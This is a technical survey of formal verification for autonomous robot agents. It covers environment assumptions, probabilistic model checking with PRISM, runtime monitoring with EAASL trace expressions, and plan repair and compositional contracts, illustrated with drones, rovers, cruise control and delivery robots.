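### Are the assumptions true?

A consistency check shows only that the assumptions don't contradict each other, so they could still be false of a real drone. The assumption that a drone gains height when it takes off depends on the motion control software, motors, propellers and altimeter, all of which Dinh and Holvoet leave outside their verification. They hope to include motion planning and control in later work, but that could not cover the assumption that the operator never aborts.

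Perception also stays outside the proof, so even the properties about altitude and distance are not quite external properties. In the landing property, distance_to_landing_location is the output of a localisation algorithm. If that algorithm is wrong by 5 metres, the drone can land 5 metres from its pad while the formula remains true. The proof still needs a bridging assumption, but a simpler one that is easier to test. It can limit the error in a percept rather than claim that the percept is correct, for example by stating that the calculated distance is never more than half a metre from the true one. Engineers can check this against survey measurements. Together with the proof, it implies that the real drone lands within half a metre of the pad.

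People who know the drone and its operators are the best judges of the other assumptions, but may not be able to read them. Dinh and Holvoet acknowledge that writing them takes expert knowledge of temporal logic. Luckcuck and colleagues suggest translating verified properties into natural language so that stakeholders can compare them with the system's requirements, and assumptions could be translated in the same way. A pilot who can't read the formula for the landing assumption might well object to it when it is written as "the drone never reaches the ground except by landing".

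Formal assumptions are also useful after the proof. Aniculăesei (2024), in *Engineering of Safety in Automated Safety-Critical Systems*, describes hazards that arise without any fault in the system, when an assumption its designers made about the environment stops being true. Aniculăesei argues that a runtime monitor that checks only the system's requirements can't detect this change if nobody has stated the assumption explicitly. Software can compare a formal assumption about measured altitude or distance directly with the readings during a flight.

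## What do models of a changing or uncertain environment add?

Dinh and Holvoet start with measurements that can change in any way, then use assumptions to rule out absurd sequences. A verifier can instead start from a list of changes the environment can make and have the checker explore every order in which they might happen. *Verifying BDI Agents in Dynamic Environments* (Archibald, Calder and colleagues, 2022) added such a list to CAN, the agent language whose earlier bigraph model had no environment.

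### Acting on the world instead of on beliefs

An environment state Θ in this model is a set of facts, such as `harsh_weather`, together with any tasks that somebody has just requested. A function δ lists the states that may come next. It often lists several without specifying which one will occur, so the environment is a non-deterministic finite automaton. Each turn of the agent's loop has three steps:

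1. The environment moves to one of the states that δ allows.
2. The agent perceives, and its beliefs B become a copy of Θ.
3. The agent advances by one step, for example by selecting a plan or carrying out an action.

The checker explores every option in step 1, so the environment can change while the agent is partway through a plan. The satellite's percepts, by contrast, could change only after an action.

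Archibald and colleagues also changed what an action does. In the original CAN, an action removes D from the agent's beliefs and adds E. The new rule makes these changes to the environment Θ instead, turning it into (Θ \ D) ∪ E, and the agent learns the result when it next perceives.

Suppose a robot closes a fire door with an action that deletes `door_open` and adds `door_shut`, and someone pushes the door open again before the robot looks.

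| Moment | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| The robot closes the door | It believes `door_shut` at once | The environment contains `door_shut`, and the robot still believes `door_open` |
| Someone reopens the door | The model has no such event | The environment contains `door_open` again |
| The robot perceives | The model has no such step, so the robot still believes `door_shut` | The robot believes `door_open` |

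Under the old rule, the robot moves on to its next job and leaves the fire door open. It tries again under the new rule, because its plan repeats until it believes `door_shut`.

Under the new rule, every action still takes effect, if only for a moment. To model a door that jams open, the verifier has to let δ undo the closing before the robot perceives it. This works because the robot perceives the same thing whether the door never closed or someone reopened it.

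### A patrol drone in bad weather

The example is a drone that patrols an area until it detects an object of interest, such as a missing person, and then returns to base. In harsh weather it should park and wait. With the names shortened, its original plans are:

```
mission : true <- goal(detection, search, false); return
search  : true <- goal(harsh_weather, patrol, false); pause
pause   : harsh_weather & ~parked <- park; wait
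pause   : harsh_weather & parked  <- wait
```

The construct `goal(S, P, F)` makes the drone repeat P until it believes S, and give up if it believes F. F is always `false` here, so the drone never gives up. The second plan uses this construct as a loop in which the drone patrols until the weather turns harsh and then pauses.

At the start the weather is fair, there is nothing to detect, and the request to patrol is waiting. The environment can then change as follows:

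| Current situation | Possible next situations |
|---|---|
| Fair weather, no object | No change, an object appears, the weather turns harsh, or both |
| Harsh weather, no object | No change, or an object appears |
| Fair weather, object present | No change, or the weather turns harsh |
| Harsh weather, object present | No change |
| Harsh weather, and the drone has waited | The weather is fair again |

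The last row overlaps with two others. It presumably takes precedence, since Archibald and colleagues write that harsh weather always improves after a while.

The main safety requirement is that the drone never returns to base in harsh weather:

¬E F (B harsh_weather ∧ ¬B returned ∧ X X B returned)

E means "in some run", F means "eventually", and X means "at the next step". The formula rules out any run in which the drone believes that the weather is harsh and does not yet believe that it has returned, but two steps later believes that it has. The formula uses two steps because the drone needs one to act and another to perceive the result.

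PRISM found the property false, and the counterexamples showed two flaws. In one, a storm arrives and the drone parks, but an object comes into view before the drone carries out `wait`. The outer goal requires only the belief `detection`, so CAN immediately ends that goal and the unfinished pause inside it, and the drone flies home through the storm.

In the other, the drone detects an object in fair weather, and the storm begins just before the drone executes `return`. The plan doesn't check the weather again. The speed controller has the same kind of gap, because it checks `safe`, then records that it is speeding up before it accelerates. The checker can find the gap here because the environment may change between two reasoning steps.

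Archibald and colleagues corrected the first plan and added another:

```
mission : true <- goal(~harsh_weather & detection, search, false);
                  goal(~harsh_weather & returned, go_home, false)
go_home : true <- goal(harsh_weather, return, false); pause
```

The search can no longer end during a storm, and the flight home is now inside a loop like the one for patrolling. In CAN, an agent can take a step inside a goal only while it does not believe that the goal's success condition holds. The drone therefore checks the weather on every cycle, including the cycle in which it orders the return.

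| | Original plans | Corrected plans |
|---|---|---|
| Never returns in harsh weather | False | True |
| Always finishes the mission | False | False |
| Always registers a requested task | True | True |
| Always starts on a registered task | True | True |
| States | 167 | 282 |
| Time to build the model | 54 s | 129 s |

Neither version always finishes, because the automaton allows runs in which no object ever appears, or in which a storm begins each time the drone is about to patrol or return. The two results about tasks cover only the single request present at the start, because the listed transitions never add a task.

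### What does "all possible environments" cover?

Archibald and colleagues claim to check all possible agent behaviours in "all possible environments". For the drone, this means every path through the five-row table, which omits many ordinary weather patterns. Harsh weather ends only after the drone executes `wait`, and then it ends immediately, so a storm can't outlast a single wait or pass while the drone is doing something else. This link seems deliberate, since Archibald and colleagues write in an earlier draft that the weather improves "after some waiting". An object that the drone can detect never moves out of view. Nothing in the table undoes `parked` or `returned` either, so the example doesn't test the case the new action rule was designed for.

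A verifier could write a less restrictive automaton, even one in which any state can follow any other. The agent's percepts would then be almost as unconstrained as the satellite's were. Archibald and colleagues count the work on AJPF by Dennis and colleagues among the methods that examine only a subset of environments. But the satellite's checker constrained the percepts it included far less than the drone's automaton does.

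Even the least constrained automaton cannot represent every situation. Its states contain only facts that the agent can believe and tasks that it can respond to, so if the drone has no belief about ice on its rotors, no modelled environment includes ice. A state also cannot contain both a fact and its negation, so the automaton cannot represent two rain sensors that disagree.

More importantly, perception is perfect because the agent's beliefs are a copy of the environment state. Archibald and colleagues note that they do not support partial observability. The bridging assumption is therefore part of the language's rules. Within the model, a proof that the drone never flies home while it believes the weather is harsh also shows that it never flies home when the weather it has just perceived is harsh. The model cannot include a storm that the drone fails to notice, so the proof does not cover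 that case.

The model also has no clock. The function δ summarises whatever changed during one cycle, however long the cycle took, which keeps the model small and avoids predicting hardware speed. But the model treats the flight home as a single step. A real drone might set off in fair weather and meet a storm ten minutes later, and the corrected plans pass the check because the model never represents the drone partway home. *Modelling Real-time Systems with Bigraphs* (2025) addresses real time in the same formalism and cites the bigraph model of BDI agents.

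### From possible runs to probable ones

The patrol drone fails the check that it always finishes, because in some runs its bad luck never ends. The automaton has no probabilities, so such a run counts like any other. If each change in the environment had a fixed probability above zero, and the drone could still finish from every state it reached, these endless runs would have a total probability of zero and the drone would finish with probability 1. Archibald and colleagues name this kind of numerical analysis as their next step.

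*A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning* (Izzo, Qu and Veres, 2018) had already presented LISA, the Limited Instruction Set Agent, which was designed for such analysis. LISA is based on Jason, an interpreter for AgentSpeak. Jason handles one event and executes one action per cycle, so a model has to represent which event and which action it chooses. LISA handles all current events and advances all active plans at once, which removes those choices and greatly reduces the number of states.

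The only choice left is between plans that respond to the same event. If no two plans have the same triggering condition, the program can be modelled as a discrete-time Markov chain, in which each state has fixed probabilities for the next state. Otherwise it is modelled as a Markov decision process, and PRISM calculates the lowest or highest probability across all possible choices of plan.

The programmer describes the environment in the same document as the plans. Each percept has a probability, an average number of cycles before it appears, and a variance. These values can depend on other percepts or on the agent's notes. Each action returns success, partial success or failure with given probabilities. A script turns the document into a PRISM model whose states record the agent's beliefs and its position in each plan.

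Izzo and colleagues tried this on a boat that searches for mines. In the program, the percept that the sea is too rough has a probability of 0.5 and an average delay of 10 cycles. In rough seas the boat parks and waits for its operators, who tell it to continue with probability 0.6 and to abort with probability 0.4. The boat may return to a missed part of a strip immediately or at the end of the mission. Checking the program with PRISM showed that the boat completes its mission within 100 steps with a probability of at least 0.6357. The model had 270,268 states and took about 38 seconds to build and 2 seconds to check. A version with extra conditions that keep plans from competing had 157,072 states and gave 0.6389.

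The four decimal places suggest too much precision, because the designer supplies the probabilities, some of which are round numbers, such as the operators' 40% chance of aborting. The model also represents only the boat's beliefs about the sea, not the sea itself. The 0.5 is the chance that the boat comes to believe the sea is too rough, so PRISM can't calculate how often that belief is wrong.

Once PRISM has built a model, it can answer further queries in seconds. Izzo and colleagues therefore suggest that the boat could use the model during a mission to select the plan most likely to succeed. AJPF checks the agent before deployment, so, as Luckcuck and colleagues point out, the checking does not affect the running agent's performance.

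### Probabilities for CAN agents

*Probabilistic BDI Agents*, by Archibald, Calder and colleagues, added probabilities to the CAN language so that a verifier could calculate how likely an agent is to complete an intention. The later *Quantitative modelling and analysis of BDI agents*, also by Archibald, Calder and colleagues (2023), shows what these probabilities add to a yes-or-no answer.

Its example is a robot that has to wrap two products before they spoil. They have deadlines of 10 and 14 agent steps. With standard wrapping, the robot has a 10% chance of dropping a product, and with premium wrapping it never drops one. The designer has to choose a rule for dividing the robot's steps between the two jobs. These are the results when the robot accepts new jobs before continuing with old ones:

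| Rule for choosing the next job to advance | Probability that both products succeed |
|---|---|
| Most urgent first | 0 |
| First in, first out | 0 |
| Alternate between the two | 0 |
| At random, favouring urgent jobs | 0.06 |
| The same, but skipping products already packed or spoiled | 0.51 |
| The same, also allowing for the steps still needed | 0.97 |

All six rules fail a check that both products always succeed. A check that both *can* succeed separates the first three rules from the rest, but gives the same result for a rule with a 0.06 probability of success as for one with 0.97. From the probabilities, the designer can see which rule to use, and that the choice of rule matters much more here than the 10% chance of dropping a product.

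The designer can also leave such choices open. In *Quantitative Verification and Strategy Synthesis for BDI Agents*, Archibald, Calder and colleagues model CAN as a Markov decision process, which a checker can use to find the strategy most likely to succeed.

*Modelling and verifying BDI agents under uncertainty* (Archibald, Sevegnani and Xu, 2025) then added uncertain beliefs and extended CAN-verify to handle them. Each belief has two numbers, which measure the evidence for and against it. The agent holds the belief if the first number is larger, its negation if the second is larger, and neither if they are equal.

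Their example is a submarine that has to find a pipeline on the seabed, survey it and send a report. It can choose one of three depths for each task. Scanning close to the seabed is more accurate, but surveying there risks tangling the thrusters in seaweed. The best strategy is to scan at the greatest depth, then survey and report at the shallowest. Each of these steps has a 90% chance of succeeding. PRISM gives a probability of 0.81 that the submarine completes the mission, and 0.73 that it comes to believe it has found the pipe, has a working thruster and has sent the report. The first figure is 0.9 × 0.9, because the mission counts as complete once the submarine has tried to send the report. The second is 0.9³, because the report must also be sent successfully.

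The worst strategy has a probability of 0. In the printed weights, the submarine starts with 3 points of evidence against `pipe_found`, and a successful scan from too far above the seabed adds 3 points in favour. The tie leaves it without the belief, which every plan for surveying the pipe requires. This explains the result better than Archibald and colleagues' suggestion that the submarine may miss the pipe from that distance. Misses alone can't reduce the probability to 0, because 40% of scans from there detect the pipe. With a starting weight of 2, the minimum would be 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, where 0.6 is the chance that the thruster survives the riskiest survey. A small change in a weight that the programmer picked can therefore determine whether a strategy works at all.

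Actions in this model change beliefs directly, as in the original CAN, and the model does not represent the pipe separately from the submarine's beliefs about it, so those beliefs cannot be wrong within the model. Archibald and colleagues chose not to use partially observable Markov decision processes, which keep the true state separate from what the agent observes. They think these require too much computation for large problems, and doubt that every uncertainty has an exact probability. They acknowledge that specifying the uncertainties remains difficult, and report promising early work using the probabilities that computer vision algorithms assign to what they recognise.

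### What happens when a sensor is wrong 2% of the time?

Calculating the effect of sensor errors requires a model that keeps the truth separate from the percept. Suppose a hospital delivery robot has a verified rule that it moves only when it believes its path is clear:

□(A move ⇒ B clear)

During one shift, the robot has to decide 50 times whether to move while a person is in its path. Each time, its detector has a 2% chance of wrongly reporting "clear", independently of the other times. The chance of at least one false "clear" is

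1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64

If the robot moves whenever it believes the path is clear, it always obeys its rule but has a 64% chance of moving towards a person at least once during the shift. Given a Markov model with separate variables for the person and the percept, a checker would compute both the 64% risk and the probability of 1 that the robot obeys its rule.

The 2% figure has to come from outside the program, ideally from trials in which engineers place people in the robot's path and count the misses. Reducing the risk to 1% per shift would require an error rate of about 0.02% per decision. To be 95% confident of a rate that low, the engineers would need about 15,000 independent trials without a miss. Even then, a rate measured in a bright corridor might not hold in a dark ward.

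Independence is a separate assumption, and it can change the answer as much as the error rate does. In every row of this table, the detector has a 2% chance of error at each decision, and makes one error per shift on average:

| How the errors occur | Chance of at least one in a shift |
|---|---|
| Independently | 64% |
| The lens is covered in 2% of shifts, and every reading is then wrong | 2% |
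| The lens is dusty in 10% of shifts, and 20% of readings are then wrong | 10% |
| Exactly one error in every shift, at a random moment | 100% |

A covered lens makes an error-free shift more likely, but when a shift goes wrong, the robot misjudges all 50 situations. An average error rate therefore isn't enough to estimate the risk. The model also needs a variable for the common cause, such as the state of the lens. LISA lets the probability of a percept depend only on other percepts and the agent's notes, so a designer would have to represent the covered lens as something the agent perceives. The submarine model treats beliefs as independent.

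Adding a second detector, the usual remedy, also helps less when the detectors' errors share a cause. If the robot moves only when both detectors report "clear", and their errors are independent, the chance of a false "clear" falls to 0.04% per decision, or about 2% per shift. If both detectors miss the same people, for example because a trolley hides them from both, the risk per shift stays at 64%.

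## What happens when the real environment breaks the assumptions?

When an assumption about the environment fails, any proof that depends on it no longer applies to the robot, but the agent carries on as before. *Verifying and Validating Autonomous Systems* (Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues, 2018) proposes a way to detect this. An engineer writes the assumptions once, and software uses them before deployment to limit the percepts that the model checker explores. After deployment, a runtime monitor, which is a program that watches the running system, uses the same assumptions and reports any event that contradicts them.

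Limiting the combinations of percepts gives the checker fewer cases to try, but it can also make the checker miss faults. The cruise-control agent has four yes-or-no percepts, so the checker must try 2⁴ = 16 combinations at each reading. If the engineer assumes that the driver never brakes and accelerates together, only 12 remain. The checker then can't find a fault that appears only when both pedals are down, and the proof doesn't apply if a real driver presses both.

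Each added assumption shrinks the set of percept sequences that the checker explores, and the proof covers the real robot only while its percepts stay within that set. The monitor checks the sequence the robot receives and raises an alarm if that sequence falls outside the set.

### One rule, used twice

In 2018 the team wrote its assumptions as trace expressions, a notation for sets of event sequences. Readers who weren't specialists found them hard to use. Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems*, therefore added EAASL, a language closer to English, and a compiler that turns it into trace expressions. An EAASL file names the agent, lists its percepts and actions, and then states constraints of three kinds:

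| Kind | Example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `when` | `when car believes driver_accelerates it believes safe` | The first percept may be present only while the second is present |
| `before` | `car believes driver_accelerates before believing at_speed_limit` | The second percept may appear only after the first has appeared at least once |
| `cause` | `the action control_mast(open) causes curiosity to believe mast(open)` | The percept must follow the action |

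A trace expression deals with three kinds of event: a percept arrives, written bel(b); a percept disappears, written not_bel(b); or the agent acts. The expression e : T means "event e, then whatever T allows". The symbol ∨ offers a choice, · joins one sequence to another, and ε is the empty sequence. The compiler turns the `when` rule above into three expressions that refer to one another. The first is

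When1 = (bel(safe) : When2) ∨ (((not_bel(driver_accelerates) : ε) ∨ (not_bel(safe) : ε)) · When1)

The monitor starts in When1, where neither percept is present. If `safe` arrives, it moves to When2. If it receives a report that either percept is absent, it stays in When1, since it has learned nothing new. The expression has no option for the arrival of `driver_accelerates`, so that event is a violation. The three expressions work like this:

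| State | Percepts present | Events that change the state | Event that counts as a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| When1 | Neither | `safe` arrives: go to When2 | `driver_accelerates` arrives |
| When2 | `safe` | `driver_accelerates` arrives: go to When3; `safe` disappears: go to When1 | None |
| When3 | Both | `driver_accelerates` disappears: go to When2 | `safe` disappears |

A filter hides all other events from this rule, and the monitor runs every rule in the file side by side.

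For model checking, the compiler lists the combinations of percepts that satisfy all the `when` rules and generates Java code that picks one at random. AJPF then explores every possible choice, as it did for the satellite. A `before` rule adds a variable that records whether the first percept has appeared, and a `cause` rule adds a test of the agent's latest action.

The compiled rule in the last row of the table assumes more than its English version, "The driver accelerates only when it is safe", which seems to restrict only the driver. The compiled rule also assumes that the situation never becomes unsafe while the driver's foot is on the accelerator. This assumption fails whenever the car in front brakes at the wrong moment.

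The order in which the monitor receives events can also lead it to report a violation. If the driver lifts their foot at the same instant that `safe` is lost, the new combination of percepts satisfies the rule, and the checker has explored it. But the monitor receives the two changes one after the other, and it reports a violation if the loss of `safe` comes first.

Generating both the checker's model and the monitor from one trace expression helps only if both translations have the same meaning. Ferrando and colleagues' 2018 definition of permitted combinations has a two-way arrow where a one-way arrow belongs. Read literally, it allows `driver_accelerates` exactly when `driver_brakes` is absent, so the driver must be pressing one pedal at every reading. The checker would then never explore the case where the driver presses neither pedal, which is normal under cruise control. The trace expression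 does allow this case, so the monitor would accept driving that the checker never covered. The 2021 definition uses a one-way arrow, and the mistake may have been only a misprint. The team leaves proving that the generated Java model matches the trace expression to future work.

### Cruise control with and without the constraints

Both papers check the same property:

□(B safe ⇒ □◇(B safe ∨ B braking))

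Once the car has believed `safe`, at every later moment it will eventually believe either that it is safe or that it is braking. The formula sets no deadline, so a car that starts braking an hour late also satisfies it.

| Year | Assumptions | Without them | With them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | The driver never uses both pedals, and accelerates only when it is safe | 4,906 states, 30 min 37 s | 1,677 states, 8 min 22 s |
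| 2021 | The driver accelerates only when it is safe, and has accelerated before the car reaches the speed limit | 7,378 states, 12 min 7 s | 2,947 states, 4 min 33 s |

The assumptions cut the checking time by almost three quarters in 2018 and by a little over 60% in 2021. In both years, a hand-written unconstrained environment gave the same number of states as the generated one, which is some evidence that the translation works when there are no constraints.

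The second assumption of 2021 fits this agent poorly, because the agent can reach the speed limit before the driver has touched the accelerator. `at_speed_limit` then arrives without an earlier `driver_accelerates`. The checker doesn't explore that run, and the monitor would report the cruise control's correct behaviour as a violation. Ferrando and colleagues explain the rule by saying that a car has to accelerate to reach the limit. EAASL can express that directly, as `car performs accelerate before believing at_speed_limit`. In this program the agent also carries out the driver's request to accelerate, so the corrected rule would cover both cases.

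The team then changed the agent so that it could no longer override the driver. The new version accelerates when the driver does, even if it doesn't believe `safe`, and does not brake while the driver is accelerating. The property is false when percepts are unconstrained, because a driver who keeps accelerating in an unsafe situation prevents the car from ever braking. It is true under the assumption that drivers accelerate only when it is safe.

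When the researchers ran this version in a motorway simulator, they caused a crash by accelerating in unsafe conditions. The monitor logged an error at that moment, as it was designed to, and recorded the event and the state of the rule it contradicted. The example is also a warning about the assumption, because the proof succeeds only if it excludes drivers who accelerate when they shouldn't, and those drivers are a main reason for wanting a safety function in a car.

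### A rover whose mast fails to open

The second experiment simulates NASA's Curiosity rover in the Robot Operating System (ROS), a widely used set of libraries for passing messages between a robot's software components. The agent drives the rover between four waypoints, a to d, and opens or closes its camera mast and robotic arm along the way.

Its eight percepts indicate whether a movement has finished, whether the wheels, mast and arm are ready, and whether the mast and the arm are open or closed. This gives 2⁸ = 256 combinations. Two `when` rules exclude those in which the mast or the arm is both open and closed, which leaves 144. Under four `cause` rules, each order to open or close the mast or arm succeeds, so after the agent orders the mast to open, for example, only 48 combinations remain. Three `before` rules require the wheels, mast and arm to be ready before any movement finishes.

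AJPF ran out of memory and crashed without these constraints, but with them it checked 10,438 states in 51 seconds. The property was that whenever the rover believes it is patrolling *a* with its mast open and its arm closed, it eventually believes it is patrolling *b* with the mast closed and the arm open.

The printed constraints don't explain why this property holds. None of them requires a movement to finish, so they seem to allow a run in which the rover waits forever at a. The same kind of run made the satellite's first property false until Dennis and colleagues added the assumption that planning succeeds. The generated model may contain a restriction that the EAASL file doesn't mention. Or perhaps no explored run reaches a with the mast open and the arm closed, in which case the implication holds trivially. Searching for such a run would settle the question.

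To test the monitor, the team made the mast fail in the simulation. The agent ordered it to open, and the percept `mast(open)` never arrived. The monitor reported a violation when the agent gave its next order, to turn the wheels, because after `control_mast(open)` the rule accepts only `mast(open)`. If the agent had waited for the mast, the monitor would have reported nothing, because a rule without a deadline can't distinguish a slow mast from a broken one. Timed trace expressions exist, but EAASL does not use them.

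Monitoring added little overhead. The monitor took about 0.5 milliseconds per event for the car and 0.68 for the rover, and neither time grew over traces of about 500 events. Memory use barely changed. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that this suits robots with limited resources, such as Curiosity, but they measured it on a four-core 2.8 GHz computer with 16 GB of memory, and a rover's processor might be considerably slower.

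### What the monitor misses

The monitor's only information about the world is the percepts the agent receives. Suppose a car's radar overestimates every gap by 20 metres. The discretisation layer sends `safe`, the driver accelerates, and the monitor accepts both events because they fit the rule. It can detect percepts that contradict each other, such as a mast that is both open and closed, but not percepts that are consistent but wrong. A monitor that checks assumptions about raw measurements could also detect an altitude that jumps from 0 to 80 metres in one step, though not an altimeter that always reads two metres too high.

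It does detect some gaps in the verifier's list of percepts. The generated expression accepts only events that involve listed percepts and actions, so if somebody forgot to list `merge_now`, its first arrival triggers an alarm. (As printed, the cruise-control file would also cause an alarm when the agent orders the car to maintain its speed, because the list of actions omits that order.)

The monitor doesn't detect percepts that change while the agent is reasoning, because the trace expression lets them change at any moment. If `safe` disappears between two reasoning steps, the monitor accepts a run that the checker never explored.

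A monitor also can't refute an assumption that something *eventually* happens. However long a satellite has waited for a route, the route might still arrive. Ferrando and colleagues describe LTL₃, a variant of temporal logic for runtime use that adds "inconclusive" to the answers true and false. The answer for the satellite's assumption that planning succeeds would stay inconclusive until the route arrived. To monitor such an assumption, engineers have to replace "eventually" with a time limit, which makes the assumption stronger.

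Even a prompt alarm may come too late. The monitor's half-millisecond delay hardly matters, because a car at 30 m/s travels only 1.5 centimetres in that time. But when the alarm sounds, the driver is already accelerating towards a car that is too close, and what happens next depends on the physics of braking. *Predictive* monitors try to gain time by using a model of the system to work out which events can still follow, so they can report a violation as soon as it becomes unavoidable. *Predictive Varanus* (2026) combines this technique with a check that events conform to a model written in CSP, a language for describing processes that communicate. Prediction adds further assumptions, because the warning is only as reliable as the model used to produce it.

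If an alarm is raised during testing, developers can revise the assumption, verify the agent again and repeat the test. For a deployed system, Ferrando and colleagues suggest handing control to a human, switching to a failsafe system, or reasoning about whether the situation is still safe. They note that a violation is not always dangerous, since a driver who presses both pedals may come to no harm. They leave distinguishing dangerous violations from harmless ones to later work.

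Each of these fallbacks needs its own justification. In the cruise-control example, the driver who would take control is the one who has just broken the assumption. Stopping is reasonable for a slow inspection robot but dangerous in the fast lane of a motorway. The argument for the fallback also can't rely on the assumption that has just failed. If the fallback program is small, a verifier can check it with unconstrained percepts instead. The one-rule safety agent that Benjumea and colleagues built in 2025 would suit this check.

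Monitoring tools for ROS can now watch more kinds of messages. The original ROSMonitoring framework dates from 2020, and a 2024 version added services, in which one component sends a request and another replies. *ROSMonitoring in Action* (2026) covers actions in ROS 2, the current generation of ROS. An action is a longer task, such as driving to a waypoint, that reports its progress and ends with a result. It closely matches an order from a BDI agent, so it is a natural place to check a `cause` rule. The paper also covers enforcement, in which the monitor intervenes, for instance by blocking a request, instead of only reporting a violation. A robot with an enforcing monitor behaves differently from the one that the verifier checked, so the intervention needs the same scrutiny as any other fallback.

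### Repairing the plans

If a path has filled with sand, the robot won't reach its destination by repeating the same plan, even with a better alarm. In their 2020 position paper, Stringer and colleagues proposed that an agent should record how its actions perform and revise its description of an action that has stopped working. In *Adaptive Cognitive Agents*, Stringer, Cardoso and colleagues implemented the idea in Gwendolen.

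Each action has a description with a precondition, an expected effect and a failure threshold. For a move from waypoint 0 to waypoint 1 it is

{at(0)} move(0,1) {−at(0), +at(1)} [4]

The robot should start at waypoint 0, and after the action it should believe `at(1)` and no longer believe `at(0)`. In the version of CAN without an environment, such an effect changes the agent's beliefs directly. Gwendolen instead compares the expected effect with the beliefs the agent has acquired through perception, and records success or failure in a fixed-length log.

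Repair begins when the log contains four failures of this action:

1. The agent collects the belief changes from the failed attempts and gives later attempts more weight. Suppose the first two failures left the robot at waypoint 3 and the last two left it where it started. "Ends at 3" scores 1 + 2 = 3, and "nothing changes" scores 3 + 4 = 7, so the new description is that the action has no effect.
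2. A planner looks for a sequence of actions that achieves the original effect, using the revised description. If all four failures had ended at waypoint 3, it could propose `move(0,1), move(3,1)`, since `move(0,1)` now takes the robot to 3.
3. The agent puts this sequence in place of the failed action wherever it occurs in its plans. Cardoso, Dennis and Fisher had published this patching step in 2019.

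The log's length and the threshold have to be chosen together. Four failures in a log of five entries mean that the action hardly ever works. With the same threshold and a log of ten, the agent would rewrite the description of an action that still succeeds six times out of ten, because the method ignores successes when it chooses the new effect.

The researchers tested the method in software with five waypoints and a plan to visit them in order. They made `move(0,1)` take the robot to waypoint 2, and varied the probability p that each route outside the original plan was available. They ran each setting ten times. From waypoint 2, the robot can always continue to 3 and 4, so a patch exists if at least one of the routes from 2, 3 or 4 to waypoint 1 is available. The chance of that is 1 − (1 − p)³, which gives the bottom row:

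| Probability that a route is available | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans repaired, out of 10 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| Expected if the planner finds every patch | 2.7 | 4.9 | 6.6 | 7.8 | 8.8 | 9.4 | 9.7 | 9.9 to 10 |

The results fit the assumption that the planner finds a patch whenever one exists. They therefore depend mostly on how many routes the map contains, and are little evidence of how often a real robot could recover. Repairs could be long when few routes were available. One repaired plan went through waypoints 2 and 3 twice.

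The method also depends on accurate perception, as Stringer and colleagues state. Suppose the robot reaches waypoint 1 every time, but its localisation software reports waypoint 3. After four of these false failures, the agent rewrites a correct action description and patches a working plan, so the robot starts a detour planned from waypoint 3 while it is at waypoint 1. *Updating Action Descriptions and Plans for Cognitive Agents* (2023), a conference manuscript on the same method, describes a test in progress on a small wheeled rover with a LiDAR sensor, partly because real sensor noise might affect the results.

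### Which proofs survive a repair?

Revising an action's description affects earlier proofs differently from patching a plan, because the description is not part of the agent's plans and revising it leaves the program unchanged. If the verifier checked a property with unconstrained percepts, it already covered the case in which the robot orders a move to waypoint 1 and receives `at(3)`, provided that `at(3)` was on the list of possible percepts, so the proof still holds. If the verifier assumed that `move(0,1)` causes `at(1)`, the proof stopped applying the first time the move failed. With a failure threshold of four, the robot then makes at least three more attempts without a proof before it starts repairs.

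Patching changes the program that AJPF checked, so the verifier has to repeat its proofs. Stringer and colleagues assumed this in 2020, but suggested that a full re-verification might be unnecessary if the new action achieves some or all of the failed action's effects. They left the exact conditions open. Achieving the same effects isn't enough to preserve safety properties. Suppose people work on the path from 3 to 1, and the robot may use it only when it believes they have left. The original plans never use that path, so they satisfy the rule. The patch `move(0,1), move(3,1)` ends at the right waypoint but breaks the rule on the way, because the planner doesn't take the rule into account.

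A patch can also have side effects that prevent a later step from running. If the replacement sequence leaves a robot's arm extended and the next action requires a folded arm, the plan stops. Stringer and colleagues want the planner to avoid such cases by taking the rest of the plan into account.

Other parts of an assurance argument can often stay as they are:

| Earlier result | After a revised description | After a patched plan |
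|---|---|---|
| Property of this agent, checked with unconstrained percepts | Survives | Needs a new check |
| Property of this agent that relies on the action's old effect | Needs a new check with a revised assumption | Needs a new check with a revised assumption |
| Property of another agent that waits for this agent's report | Survives, but someone must show again that the report arrives | Survives, but someone must show again that the report arrives |
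| Proof about physics, such as the safe distance between cars | Survives unless the action failed because of worn hardware, such as weak brakes | The same, but the patched agent must be shown to obey the proof's conditions |

New checks take time the robot may not have. The constrained checks described above took between 51 seconds and more than eight minutes for small programs on ordinary computers. Stringer and colleagues consider re-verification feasible if the robot has idle periods, but perhaps not if it needs a patch quickly.

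They also discuss verifying patches in advance. A verifier could replace each action in a plan with any sequence of up to, say, three unspecified actions, and check that the property holds whatever those actions do. Short patches would then need no new check. The difficulty is state explosion. With the Curiosity rover's eight percepts and no constraints, three unspecified actions allow 256³ percept sequences, or almost 17 million. Many of these describe impossible outcomes, and programmers would have to add plans for them to make the proof succeed.

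Stringer and colleagues recommend that systems such as autonomous drones, for which learning from failure may be unsafe, make a controlled stop instead of trying to recover. A drone in flight has to land before it can stop, so its landing plan must not depend on the action that has just failed.

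## How is a proof about reasoning combined with evidence about the rest of the robot?

AJPF proofs cover the decision program, and Dinh and Holvoet's proofs also cover the discretisation layer. A claim about the whole robot also needs evidence about its localisation, motion control and sensors, which might be a test report for one component and a code review for another. Compositional verification combines this evidence with the proofs. Engineers write a contract for each component, check the component against it by a suitable method, and deduce what the contracts together imply.

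A contract consists of an assumption A(i) about the component's inputs and a guarantee G(o) about its outputs. Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2022), in *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems*, give it this meaning:

A(i) ⇒ ◇G(o)

Whenever the component receives an input that satisfies A, it eventually produces an output that satisfies G. If the input doesn't satisfy A, the contract requires nothing. It also sets no deadline for the output.

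### Joining contracts

Suppose a hospital delivery robot has three components in a row:

| Component | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Localisation | The laser scanner can see at least two walls | The estimated position is within 0.5 m of the true one |
| Agent | The estimated position is within 1 m of the true one | It orders a move to a waypoint on the approved route |
| Navigation | The ordered waypoint is on the approved route | The robot stops within 0.25 m of that waypoint |

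To join them, each component's output must be the next one's input, and each guarantee must imply the next assumption:

G_localisation ⇒ A_agent and G_agent ⇒ A_navigation

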